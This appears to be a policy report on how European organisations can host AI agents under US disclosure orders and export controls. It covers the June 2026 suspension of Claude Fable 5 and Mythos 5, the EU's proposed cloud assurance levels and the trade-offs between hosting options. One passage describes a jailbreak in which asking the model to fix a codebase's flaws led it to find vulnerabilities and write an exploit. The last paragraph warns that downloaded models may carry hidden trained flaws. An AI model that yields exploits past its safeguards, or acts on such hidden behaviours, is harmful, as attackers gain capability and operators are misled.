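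If the companies' figures are right, an ordinary business is very unlikely to have its data handed over under a US court order. The figures are less reassuring for a defence supplier or a ministry, because foreign intelligence agencies are more likely to want their data and secret requests are the hardest to count. The figures also come from cloud companies, so they don't show how often AI companies receive orders for agents' transcripts.

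De Bilbao added that the EU has a comparable power. Under its 2023 e-evidence regulation, authorities in one member state can order a provider to produce electronic evidence wherever the data are stored. European customers can at least vote for the politicians who write that law and challenge its use in European courts.

### Promises about a kill switch

The inquiry also asked about a "kill switch", an American order to cut off a service in Europe. De Bilbao called this extremely unlikely, or even impossible, and said it would be suicidal for Microsoft after all its investment in Europe. AWS promised to do everything it could to keep its services running. Customers of the separate European cloud it opened in January would get twelve months' notice if it shut that cloud down. Google said that if its services were interrupted, it would give customers access to its code, although they would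 need engineers to run it.

The US had already cut off one person's access to some American services by imposing sanctions on Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court. American companies generally can't serve people on the sanctions list, and Google's representative confirmed that Guillou couldn't open a Gmail account, even for private use. Microsoft said it had not cut off services to the court itself.

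These promises describe what the companies would choose to do, but a government order can take that choice away, as one did thirty days after the hearing.

### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on 9 June. Fable had strong safeguards and was available to the public, while Mythos had fewer and was available only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity work.

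On Friday, 12 June, at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, Anthropic received a letter from US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, including foreigners working temporarily in the US and its own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if Anthropic failed to comply, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026).

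Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available. The developer Simon Willison recorded the shutdown with a script that sent Fable a greeting about once a minute. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (Willison, 2026) includes the log, which shows a normal reply just before 9:58 p.m. and, about a minute later, an error with a suggestion to use Opus 4.8 instead. The shutdown therefore came less than five hours after the letter arrived, and most customers probably didn't know about the letter for much of that time.

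Agents make it even harder to sort users by nationality. A chatbot company could in principle ask each user for a passport, but an agent's requests often come from a company's account, and an automatic trigger may have started the agent. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that a business may also have to control access through internal tools and autonomous agents, because foreign employees can use a restricted model indirectly. If an American company's agent writes a report with Fable and sends it to an Austrian employee in Vienna, it isn't clear whether that employee has had access to the model.

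### The reasons for the order

Lutnick gave no reasons in the letter. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it understood the government to be worried about a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. The technique was essentially to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. The concern was that attackers could use Fable to find weaknesses in other people's software.

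Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported that researchers at Amazon had used the technique to make Fable identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable ones, including the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the same exploit.

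This is good evidence that the reported jailbreak gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere. It is weaker evidence about the government's fears, since officials may have worried that someone would find a broader jailbreak next. Anthropic also had an obvious interest in playing down the problem. *Anthropic cuts top-tier AI access after US foreigner ban* (Martin, 2026) reports that the two sides were already in conflict because the company had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. That conflict makes the government's motives harder to judge, but it doesn't prove that the order was a punishment.

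### How access returned

On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos. These partners were American organisations that operate or defend critical infrastructure. Fable stayed offline (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026).

The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Fable returned to Anthropic's own services worldwide the next day. Customers who bought it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had to wait until Anthropic reconnected those services. On 30 June, Anthropic and the government were still discussing foreign partners' access to Mythos.

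By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. It also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming, so some customers got back a slightly less useful model. The company promised the government earlier access to test powerful new models and their safeguards. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) notes that it was unclear which changes had satisfied the Commerce Department, particularly on access by foreigners.

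During the same period, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small set of approved customers at the US government's request. A European company can therefore lose access to a new American model, or never get it, without any formal order.

### Whether using a model is an export

Export controls usually cover things that leave the country, such as chips, software and technical designs. They also cover "deemed exports", in which a foreigner inside the US receives controlled technology. Lutnick's letter treated access to a model over the internet the same way.

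He cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown. One allows temporary controls on new technologies that are essential to national security. The other allows the Commerce Department to require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The department had never before used these grounds to require a licence for every foreigner.

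The department had also advised otherwise in 2009, 2011 and 2014, when it issued advisory opinions that using software remotely is not an export if the user doesn't receive the underlying technology or source code. A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's supporters thought it lacked that power.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the government's position doubtful for similar reasons. Someone who sends Fable a prompt gets an answer but never sees the model's parameters or code. The government could reply by pointing to distillation, in which a competitor asks a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. But the rules on deemed exports don't cover compiled programs, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work out the original code from them,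 so it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make access to a model a deemed export.

No court has decided the question. Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June but dropped its case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export control office, told Congress in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not have to (S&P Global, 2026). The government can therefore try such an order again, and a legal challenge would probably take longer than 18 days.

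Even if a court ruled that a prompt is not an export, a European data centre might not benefit. Harvard Law Review accepts that giving someone a model's parameters probably does count as releasing technology. A company that copies a closed model to servers in Frankfurt sends those parameters abroad, which looks more like a traditional export than answering a European's question from Virginia does.

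### The European reaction

Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* that Thomas Regnier, a European Commission spokesperson, acknowledged that the new models raised serious cybersecurity concerns but said that emergency measures should not discriminate against partners. According to Foo, Regnier also said the episode further illustrated why Europe needs more technological sovereignty. The Commission had proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA), its own response to Europe's technological dependence, nine days before the order.

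Politicians used stronger language. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and said others can unplug infrastructure they control. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* described the suspension as the kill switch made real. In Britain, the MP Al Carns said hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost access to Fable.

*The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) reports disagreement about what to do next. The German MEP Sergey Lagodinsky wanted the EU to pool computing capacity with countries such as Canada, Australia and the UK. Sandra Wachter of the University of Oxford argued for smaller, more efficient models rather than a race to match the American ones, because closing a gap of a few percentage points might not justify the cost.

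Some of the alarm was exaggerated. Fable had been on sale for three days, so hardly any hospital could have come to depend on it, and the model most customers had used the week before still worked. There is no evidence that the US meant to pressure Europe, and Americans lost access too. But the order did single out foreigners, and the first organisations to get Mythos back were American. It also showed that the US government can withdraw a model from Europe within hours, whatever its reasons. A European customer has to plan for this, because the next order could cover a model it has used for a year.

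### Which agents would have kept working

The location of the harness made no difference on 12 June. A developer in Vienna who ran an agent on a laptop lost access to Fable, and so did a company whose agent ran on Anthropic's servers, because both depended on the same model. A regional setting for inference wouldn't have helped either, because the order applied to foreigners everywhere.

The table compares five arrangements. The middle column shows what a US order to an outside provider could reach, excluding anything the agent sends to other services through its tools.

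| Arrangement | Stored data within reach of a US order to a provider | Effect of the June order |
|---|---|---|
| Local agent using Fable 5 | Prompts and outputs that Anthropic keeps for 30 days | Stopped |
| Agent hosted by Anthropic, using Fable 5 | The same, plus transcripts, files and memory | Stopped |
| Operator's own harness in Europe, using Fable 5 through an American cloud company | Prompts and outputs that the cloud company keeps for 30 days | Stopped |
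| Agent hosted by a European company that runs its own model | Usually none, unless the company has American subcontractors or comes under US jurisdiction | None |
| Harness and open-weight model on the operator's own servers | None | None |

An agent with downloaded weights would have kept running because its operator doesn't need anyone's permission to run a file already on its disk. But an operator that rents its servers from an American cloud company could still lose them under a different order. A government could also stop a company in its country from publishing the model's next version, which would leave the operator with a working model that slowly falls behind.

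Hosting matters much more if an order targets a customer instead of a model. Suppose the Austrian insurer had switched its claims agent to Fable on 10 June. At 3:59 a.m. on Saturday in Vienna, the agent's requests would have started to fail. An employee could have switched the agent to Opus 4.8, tested a few claims and had it working again by lunchtime, though perhaps not quite as well. The agent's transcripts and memory would still have been there.

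Sanctions against the insurer itself are far less likely, but they would do more damage. Anthropic would have to close the account, and the insurer would lose the model, the harness, the transcripts and the agent's memory all at once. If the insurer ran the harness and kept the records on its own servers, it would still have to find another model, but it could give that model the full history of every open claim.

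## What would the EU's proposed cloud sovereignty rules require?

CADA would require public bodies to match their activities to one of four assurance levels, which are grades of protection from foreign control, and to use cloud services recognised at that level. The European Commission can't stop an American court from ordering disclosure or the US government from withdrawing a model, so it is trying to change what European governments buy. It published the proposal on 3 June 2026, shortly before the order that took Fable offline.

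The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) justifies the rules partly with market shares. EU companies' share of the European cloud market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has not grown since. Three non-EU companies have more than 70%. The proposal also aims to triple Europe's data-centre capacity within five to seven years and to support European AI research, including a platform for running large numbers of agents. The purchasing rules matter most for someone choosing where to host an agent.

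### Duties for public buyers

The proposed rules would impose duties on public buyers. Private companies could still use any agent, and cloud companies would need an assurance level only to sell to the public sector.

Each member state would have to identify the public activities that use cloud services and help preserve public order, first within a year of the law entering into force and then every two years. EU institutions would do the same for their own activities. The relevant areas include energy, health, water, defence, border control and the courts. For each listed activity, the state would choose level 2, 3 or 4. It would have to consider how sensitive the data are and what could happen if a foreign government obtained them or if the service stopped. All other public activities would need level 1. The Commission would set the method and could overrule a state's choice.

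A public body that has to move to another service would have at most 12 months to do so. If the law entered into force on 1 January 2028, the first assessments would be due by 1 January 2029, and any resulting moves would have to finish by about the start of 2030. That schedule is tight for a body that uses a hosted agent, because it would have to transfer the session histories, set up the agent's permissions again and test a different model on its own work.

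A public body could still buy an unrecognised service if no adequate recognised one exists, if a similar tender in the previous year attracted no suitable bids, or if following the rules would be disproportionately expensive. The first exception could be important for agents, because the strongest models are American. It wouldn't apply if the buyer caused the shortage by writing its requirements too narrowly. A ministry would have a good case if it had tested European agents on its tax software and found that none could repair it, but not if it had simply asked for Claude by name.

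Private companies in critical sectors such as banking and energy could carry out similar assessments voluntarily, and the Commission could make them compulsory in particular circumstances. Insurance is not one of these sectors, so the Austrian insurer with the claims agent would have no duties under CADA. The Commission still expects private companies in regulated industries to copy the public sector's requirements.

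### The four levels

The European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) list the criteria for each level, and the table gives the main ones. "Foreign" means from outside the EU. The rules for subcontractors cover those that contract directly with the provider and help deliver the service.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Provider based in the EU | Provider and subcontractors based in the EU | As level 2 | As level 2 |
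| Servers | In the EU, unless the buyer explicitly requires otherwise | In the EU | In the EU | In the EU |
| Customer data | In the EU, unless the buyer explicitly requires otherwise | As level 1 | As level 1 | As level 3, but sensitive data can never leave the EU |
| Staff | No general rule | In the EU, with EU citizens available if the buyer needs them | EU citizens in the EU | EU citizens in the EU |
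| Technical support | May come from outside the EU, with safeguards | Only from within the EU | Only from EU residents, and not from foreign-controlled companies | As level 3 |
| Foreign control of the provider | Acceptable in most cases | Acceptable if safeguards prevent foreign access and disruption | Not acceptable, unless the Commission has recognised the country | Not acceptable |
| Foreign software | No general rule | Acceptable with code audits, blocks on remote interference and a plan for replacing it | As level 2 | Foreign companies may not control its development |
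| Security | Current standards | "Substantial" certificate | "Substantial" certificate | "High" certificate |

A service must also meet all the criteria of the levels below its own. Level 1 has one restriction on foreign-controlled providers, which is that their home country must not require them to report software flaws to its authorities before anyone is known to have exploited them. Chinese law requires early reporting of flaws, while the US has no general rule of this kind. From level 2 upwards, foreign-operated AI systems may not train on data generated by the customer's use of the service.

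"Control" means the ability to exercise decisive influence over a company, directly or through other companies. Auditors would examine every owner with at least 5% of the capital or votes. They would also examine vetoes, loans and long supply contracts. A company registered in Dublin with an American parent would therefore count as foreign-controlled, even if all its staff were Irish.

The criteria cover software but not hardware, so even a level 4 service could run on American chips.

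### How much of the public sector each level would cover

In the *Impact Assessment Report* (2026) that accompanies the proposal, the European Commission assumes that 70% of public-sector uses would need level 1, 20% level 2, 9% level 3 and 1% level 4. In its example of a publicly owned water company, billing, payroll and recruitment are candidates for level 1, while the systems that monitor the water and warn of problems are candidates for the higher levels. The higher levels depend on public order and not on privacy alone, so an agent that answers questions about water bills would probably need only level 1, even though it could read the personal details of every household in the city.

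These percentages are rough. The Commission talked to three public authorities, which represent about 200 of an estimated 6,400 public buyers in the most critical sectors. It also used estimates from the designers of SecNumCloud, the French certification scheme for secure cloud services. They estimated that 10% of public uses needed more protection than the scheme offers, and that the scheme would suit 20% to 25% of the rest. That is 18% to 22.5% of all public uses, and the Commission chose 20% for level 2.

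The estimate is based on the number of uses, not spending. One defence system can cost more than a hundred payroll systems, so the top two levels could account for much more than 10% of spending.

### Who would check the providers

For level 1, providers would assess themselves and publish a statement that they meet the criteria. A national authority would check the evidence, except that small and medium-sized companies would get recognition automatically.

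For levels 2 to 4, the provider would choose and pay an independent auditor. The auditor's fee could not depend on the result, and the auditor could not have sold the provider related services in the previous year. The national authority would then have 60 days to examine the audit, and authorities in other member states would have another 60 to object. The Commission would settle any remaining dispute. An auditor would review the service every year, and a public register would list all recognised services.

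Providers would pay their own auditors, which creates a conflict of interest. A second check by an authority reduces this problem, but the authority in charge would be in the country where the provider has its main EU establishment. For many American technology companies that is Ireland, so a small number of Irish officials could make decisions for the public sector of the whole EU.

### The exception for recognised countries

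Providers under the control of a foreign country could qualify for level 3 if the Commission recognised that country. It would have to meet six conditions:

- The Commission has decided that the country protects personal data adequately.
- The country can't use its power over a provider to obtain non-personal data in ways that conflict with EU law.
- It can't force a provider to disrupt its service or apply sanctions, unless the sanctions are legitimate under EU or national law.
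- It doesn't prevent providers from supplying the latest technology.
- Its market is open to EU cloud companies.
- It gives EU companies equivalent access to its public contracts.

The United States would fail several of these requirements as currently drafted. The EU's data protection decision for the United States covers only companies that have joined the Data Privacy Framework, the CLOUD Act lets US courts demand data held in Europe, and in June the US government made a company withdraw its newest models.

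While preparing the proposal, the Commission discussed its options with Japan, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, which all have data protection decisions. These countries also have their own sanctions, which the Commission would have to find legitimate under European law.

### Does a hosted agent count as a cloud service?

CADA takes its definition of a cloud service from NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity directive. A cloud service gives customers on-demand remote access to a shared pool of computing resources that can grow and shrink. Under Recital 10, one of the introductory paragraphs that guide how courts interpret the law, this includes on-demand access to AI systems hosted and operated remotely. CADA defines an AI agent as an AI system, or a coordinated set of them, that uses tools and acts with some autonomy, so the cloud service definition also covers hosted agents.

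The rules apply less clearly to an interface that gives access only to a model. The EU's AI Act distinguishes a model from an AI system, which is a model with further parts such as a user interface. A company that sells only model access could therefore argue that recital 10 doesn't apply to it. But its customers rent time on a shared pool of computers, which fits the basic definition. The Commission's impact assessment also uses the term "cloud and AI computing services" for supplying the computing resources that run AI systems. A model interface is probably covered, but lawmakers would need to add a sentence to make that certain.

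| What the public body uses | Covered cloud service |
|---|---|
| Agent hosted by a provider | The hosted agent service |
| Agent on an employee's laptop or the body's own server, with remote inference | Probably the model interface, but not the harness |
| Open-weight model and harness on rented servers | The rented servers |
| Open-weight model and harness on the body's own servers | None |

A city could therefore avoid the rules by running everything on its own hardware, but not by moving only the harness to a laptop, because the prompts would still go to a remote model.

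### Does the nationality of the model matter?

Recital 10 covers only the delivery of an AI system and excludes "the AI system itself and its underlying model". The levels therefore generally depend on who hosts the model rather than who made it. A European company could run an American or Chinese open-weight model on European servers and apply for level 3.

The maker's nationality still matters for closed models, because only the maker and its chosen cloud partners can run them. If a European company sells an agent but sends each prompt to an American company, the American company is its subcontractor. At level 2 that subcontractor has to be based in the EU, and at level 3 it can't be under American control unless the Commission recognises the US.

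It is unclear whether even an open-weight model would qualify at level 4. Foreign companies must not control how the software develops, including its maintenance and long-term future. If a model counts as software, a Chinese open-weight model would fail even if the user has downloaded the current version, because its maker decides what the next version will be. But EU law defines software as computer code, while a model's parameters are numbers, and recital 10 excludes the model whether or not it counts as software.

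The harness is code, but it may also be part of the "AI system itself", which recital 10 excludes. An auditor could reasonably decide either way. The Commission should settle this before anyone builds a level 4 agent for a defence ministry.

Public buyers would also have to reward European technology when they buy innovative cloud services or AI systems, and bids can earn points for using models developed in the EU. The Commission suggests a maximum of 15 points out of 120, and these points must not decide the contract. A European model could help a bid slightly, whatever the service's level.

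### One American agent at each level

Suppose an Austrian city wants to use Claude Managed Agents, bought directly from Anthropic, to sort building permit applications. This would probably need only level 1.

The service would have failed in late November 2026 because Anthropic offered no European region for it. The city could get around this by explicitly requiring storage outside the EU, but doing so just to make a product eligible would be strange. If Anthropic offered a European region through a company based in the EU, its American ownership would not be an obstacle, although a US court could still order it to disclose the city's data.

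The rules would also affect web search, because the agent's search terms may include an applicant's address. At level 1, customer data would have to stay in the EU unless the city explicitly requires otherwise. The city would need to cover searches in the contract, choose a search service that keeps the data there, or switch off web search.

Now suppose the city wants the same agent to monitor its water supply, and the Austrian government has chosen level 2. The provider would need staff and support in Europe, a security certificate and code audits. Above all, it would have to prevent the US from reading the data or disrupting the service. The auditor should ask for evidence that the provider is "legally, technically and operationally" unable to comply with a foreign request.

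This would be very hard for a hosted agent with a closed American model. The provider would need something like confidential computing so that it could not read the prompts. It would also need a European company with its own copy of the model, which the American parent could not switch off. Few AI companies would accept that, and sending the copy abroad might require a US export licence.

A provider could argue that losing a model doesn't interrupt the service if the agent can switch to another one. Since recital 10 excludes the model from the service, an auditor might accept this argument. The city would still want to know whether the replacement could monitor water as well as the original.

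The agent would fail level 3 because an American company controls the provider, unless the Commission recognised the United States. It would fail level 4 even with that recognition.

### How the Commission already buys cloud services

The Commission already has a way of grading cloud services for its own purchases. Its Cloud Sovereignty Framework of October 2025 sets eight objectives: six kinds of sovereignty (strategic, legal, data and AI, operational, supply-chain and technological), security, and environmental sustainability. For each objective, a service gets a level from 0 (no sovereignty) to 4 (full digital sovereignty). A buyer can set minimum levels, then use a weighted score to compare the services that meet them.

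The framework is a purchasing tool that lets a strong result on one objective partly make up for a weaker one, as long as the service meets every minimum. Under CADA, a service must meet every criterion of a level to qualify for it, and the levels have legal consequences across the public sector.

The Commission used the framework in a €180 million tender and chose the winners in April 2026. One winning bid relies on S3NS, which runs Google's cloud technology in French data centres. S3NS is a joint venture between Google and the French defence and technology company Thales, which controls it.

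Whether this is sovereign depends on which risk is considered. A US order to Google would not directly reach data that only S3NS holds. But if Google had to stop supplying updates, S3NS's software would slowly become outdated and less secure.

A company like S3NS would probably do fairly well under CADA. A note in the annexes confirms that joint ventures between EU and foreign companies can qualify, and the context suggests this means level 3. S3NS would still have to pass the test of who controls it. It would presumably fail level 4, because Google controls the software's development.

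### The argument over the proposal

CCIA Europe is a technology industry association whose members include Amazon and Google. In *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation* (2026), it objects that the proposal excludes trusted companies because of where they are headquartered and how they are organised. It argues that this would leave European users with fewer products to choose from just when Europe needs computing capacity to grow quickly. It expects the rules to close the market step by step.

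Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, also describes the act as "squarely aimed" at the position of US cloud companies in Europe. It reports that a senior Commission official celebrated the launch as "Tech Liberation Day!"

The objection is correct for levels 3 and 4, where foreign ownership disqualifies a provider however good its service is. But foreign-controlled companies could still compete for the other 90% of uses, if the Commission's estimate is right. Protecting data from a foreign government's orders is also hard without considering which companies have to obey them, and the location of a company's headquarters is a crude but relevant test of that.

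*The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (Irion, 2026) makes nearly the opposite criticism, that CADA is more likely to "preserve the status quo" than to help European alternatives grow. Irion, a legal scholar at the University of Amsterdam, wrote the report with Zuzanna Warso of the think tank Open Future.

Their main reason is the public-order threshold, which leaves about 70% of public activities at level 1 without any risk assessment. They also worry that the levels would become maximums, so a city that wanted level 3 for its schools might not be able to demand it. Level 2 would still allow "sovereign cloud" arrangements involving the large American companies.

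Irion and Warso also object that the training ban covers data generated by the use of a service, but doesn't explicitly cover everything a customer puts into it. If a city's agent reads a building plan, the record of its tool calls is clearly generated data, but the plan itself may not be. They want providers to get the public body's explicit permission before training any AI system on either kind of data.

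They would also include critical hardware, require the Commission to publish its reasons for recognising a foreign country, and give oversight to an independent board. The Commission is exposed to diplomatic pressure, and recognition would be an obvious request for the United States to make in trade talks.

Widening the public-order threshold, as Irion and Warso want, would strengthen CCIA Europe's complaint. Under a World Trade Organization agreement, the EU has promised other countries access to many of its public contracts. The agreement allows exceptions to protect public order, which the Commission relies on, but such an exception is easier to defend for a police database than for a library catalogue.

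European telecoms companies also want changes. Some run their own clouds, which a stricter level 2 would help, and some sell services built on American technology, which it would hurt.

CADA's effect depends largely on how auditors apply level 2. If they accept contracts and technical safeguards from American-owned companies, the rules would bar those companies from only about 10% of public uses. If they insist that a provider must be unable to obey a US order, the figure could approach 30%. The criteria are loose enough to allow either reading, but the Commission seems to expect a fairly strict one, since it thinks level 2 would suit the same type of providers as SecNumCloud.

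### Where Parliament and the Council stand

CADA needs the approval of both the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments. The two have an equal say, according to *Cloud and AI Development Act*, a page in the Parliament's register of laws in progress.

Parliament and the Council both asked for a law of this kind. A 2025 report in Parliament called for a definition of sovereign cloud, and in December 2025 the Council called for common criteria that would address the reach of foreign laws. They are therefore likely to disagree about the specific criteria. Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026) predicts that the sovereignty rules will be a central point of dispute between them.

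The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), updated on 18 November, still describes the act as a proposal. It reports support from several European organisations and objections mostly from outside the EU. Neither Parliament nor the Council appears to have adopted a negotiating position by early December 2026, so the levels, definitions and deadlines could change. The proposal's annexes also need correcting, because they cite the wrong article for the exception for recognised countries.

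## What choices does a European organisation have?

A European organisation has five main options for hosting an agent. It can use an American AI company's own hosted agents, or get an American model through the European region of an American cloud. It can use a separate European company that runs American cloud technology, such as the AWS European Sovereign Cloud, S3NS or Bleu. It can pay a European host to run a Mistral model or another open-weight model. Or it can run such a model on its own hardware.

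The table compares these options as they stood in early December 2026. A "cut-off" here means a US order that stops American companies from offering a model or serving the customer.

| Option | Data location | Exposure to foreign orders | After a cut-off | Capability | Cost | Who monitors for misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American provider's own agents | Often the US | High | Agent stops, and records may be out of reach | Best | Pay per use | Provider |
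| American model in an American cloud's European region | EU, if the customer chooses European routing | High | Agent stops, but records survive if the customer keeps them elsewhere | Best or close to it | Pay per use, sometimes more than for worldwide routing | Mainly the cloud company |
| European unit or joint venture | EU | Medium for a unit with an American parent, lower for a European-controlled venture | May continue, but updates could end | Limited by the models on offer | Pay per use, plus more set-up work | Host to some extent, and the customer |
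| European host with an open-weight model | EU | Low, unless the host has American owners, business or subcontractors | Continues | At least three months behind | Pay per use or rented servers | Host if the contract provides for it, otherwise the customer |
| Own hardware with an open-weight model | On site | Lowest | Continues | Limited by the hardware | High at first, then mostly staff and electricity | Customer alone |

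### American models in a European region

An organisation that buys directly from an American AI company gets the newest models and a finished agent service. In late November, Anthropic's customers also had to accept data storage in the US.

An American cloud provider can keep the data in Europe. AWS's *Regional availability by models* describes three routes for a request to Amazon Bedrock. The request can stay in a single region such as Frankfurt, move between regions within the EU, or go to any commercial region in the world. Worldwide routing is cheaper for some models. The developer chooses the route with a prefix in the model's name, so typing "global" instead of "eu" could send a hospital letter out of Europe.

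Until December, Bedrock offered Claude but not Anthropic's hosted agent service. On 2 December Amazon opened a preview of Claude Managed Agents for Amazon Bedrock, which combines Anthropic's harness with AWS-operated infrastructure, according to Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership* (2026). A buyer should check that the preview covers a European region before planning around it. Amazon also sells Quick, an assistant for office work. *Amazon Quick is now available on desktop* (Dina, 2026) reports that Quick has run in Frankfurt since March and keeps inference within Europe.

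US court orders and export controls still apply to Amazon in Frankfurt, so a customer that chooses this option can best protect itself by running the harness and keeping the records on its own servers.

### European companies with American technology

The AWS European Sovereign Cloud opened in Brandenburg in January 2026. According to Fröhlich and Söldner in *AWS Sovereign Cloud*, it has its own corporate structure under German law, and only EU-based staff operate it. But Amazon owns it, so US disclosure orders may still reach its data.

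The main drawback of Amazon's European sovereign cloud for agents is its limited choice of models. In May, Amazon announced that its own Nova 2 Lite and open-weight models from Mistral and OpenAI would arrive in the following months. The Korean journalist 최 (2026) reports in *AWS, 유럽 소버린 클라우드에 구글 '젬마4' 정식 제공* that Google's Gemma 4 became the first open-weight family there in September. The Mistral and OpenAI models must therefore have taken longer. Neither announcement includes Claude. Bedrock was on the sovereign cloud's service list in September, but Amazon Quick wasn't.

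Gemma 4 can still run an agent because it can produce tool calls. Bedrock accepts requests to it in OpenAI's format, so a developer can connect an existing harness by changing the address and access key. All inference stays in Brandenburg. But AWS's *Google* lists the largest version at 30.7 billion parameters, which is about a hundredth as many as the largest open-weight models have.

S3NS and Bleu go further because European companies control them. Bleu, a venture of Orange and Capgemini, runs Microsoft's technology. Like S3NS, it depends on its American partner for updates. Neither automatically offers every model and agent its partner sells, so a buyer has to check the venture's own list.

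The model can also come from another company. One winning bid in the European Commission's cloud tender combines S3NS with Mistral. It received SEAL-2, the minimum grade. According to the European Commission's *Commission advances cloud sovereignty through strategic procurement* (2026), the other three winners develop their own technology and reached SEAL-3, a grade for services that suppliers outside the EU can't disrupt.

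### European hosts and Mistral

Those three winners are Scaleway, STACKIT, and a partnership of Post Telecom, OVHcloud and Clever Cloud. EU institutions can buy from all four winners for up to six years. The tender covered general cloud services, so an institution that wants an agent may itself still have to set up the harness and the model.

Some European companies do more of the work for the customer. Mistral has its own agent service, and in September it announced a managed AI platform with Numspot, a French cloud company. Numspot's founders include Bouygues Telecom and Dassault Systèmes, and the platform is meant for public bodies and regulated companies (LeMagIT, *PaaS IA souveraine*, 2026). The partners were only beginning to seek SecNumCloud certification at the time (Boero, *Mistral et Numspot s'allient pour une intelligence artificielle*, 2026), so the announcement isn't enough for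 a ministry that needs a certified platform.

A European host could also be bought by an American company or add American models to its catalogue. *On ne rend pas un pays souverain* (Belfiore, 2026) describes a contract clause that would give a European public body access to Clever Cloud's technical resources if the company ever came under non-European control. Clever Cloud has also opened its AI service to American models. A customer should ask whether a host runs such a model on its own servers or forwards the prompts to an American company.

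### The price in capability

A customer that gives up closed American models also gives up some capability. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this loss as a time lag. It uses an index that scores models from different years on a common scale, and looks up when a publicly available closed model first reached each open-weight model's score.

| Model | Score | Closed model that reached this level first | Lag on 3 December 2026 |
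|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, the best closed model | 368 | None | None |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model (China) | 337 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 93 days |
| Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model | 323 | Claude Fable 5 | 177 days |

An organisation with enough hardware can now download Ergo, which scores about as well as Claude Fable 5, the model that the US government withdrew in June. No order to Anthropic or Amazon could delete the organisation's copy of Ergo.

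The lag grows every day until a better open-weight model comes out. Kimi was 64 days behind when its Chinese developer, Moonshot, released the weights on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind.

Other measurements give somewhat different results. Epoch AI, a research group, found an average gap of four months since January 2026 on its own index. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of roughly 4–6 months on public tests but 8–10 months on private ones. The private results may be a better guide to real work, because developers can't train a model on questions they have never seen, and an organisation's own files are also new to the model.

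A model's rank can also change quickly. In October, Kimi scored 55 on another index, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 (Willison, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). By early December, it trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points (EconoTimes, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level*, 2026).

Raschka gives no figure for Mistral, but since Kimi leads the open-weight models, Mistral's open-weight models must be at least three months behind on his measure, and probably more. Mistral's main advantage is a single European contract for the whole agent. That could easily matter more than a few index points for sorting invoices, but less for finding a subtle flaw in a large program.

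Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that open models will spread most in repetitive automation. This seems plausible, because the operator can test a model thoroughly on a repetitive task and stop paying for capability that the task doesn't need.

### What Chinese weights depend on

The three-month figure depends on a Chinese model. A European host can run Kimi without sending Moonshot any prompts, but it still depends on Moonshot for better versions and on the Chinese government to let Moonshot publish them.

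On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models and agents. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers the deployment of restricted models abroad. It exempts technology already public through open-source releases and would simplify licensing for exporters of open-source technology. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

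Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights less than three weeks after the draft appeared, so the proposal hasn't ended such releases. But under the simplified procedure, a company would still need a licence, which the government could refuse for a future model. If Chinese companies stopped publishing weights, European users would keep today's models and rely on Ergo's successors, from an American company, for newer ones. Only a strong European model would free them from depending on either Chinese or American companies.

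An organisation that downloads the weights also can't see how the developer trained the model. The model could have learned to give slanted answers on some subjects or to write insecure code in rare circumstances. Running it on a European server doesn't remove such flaws, so the operator has to limit what the agent can do and test it on the intended task.

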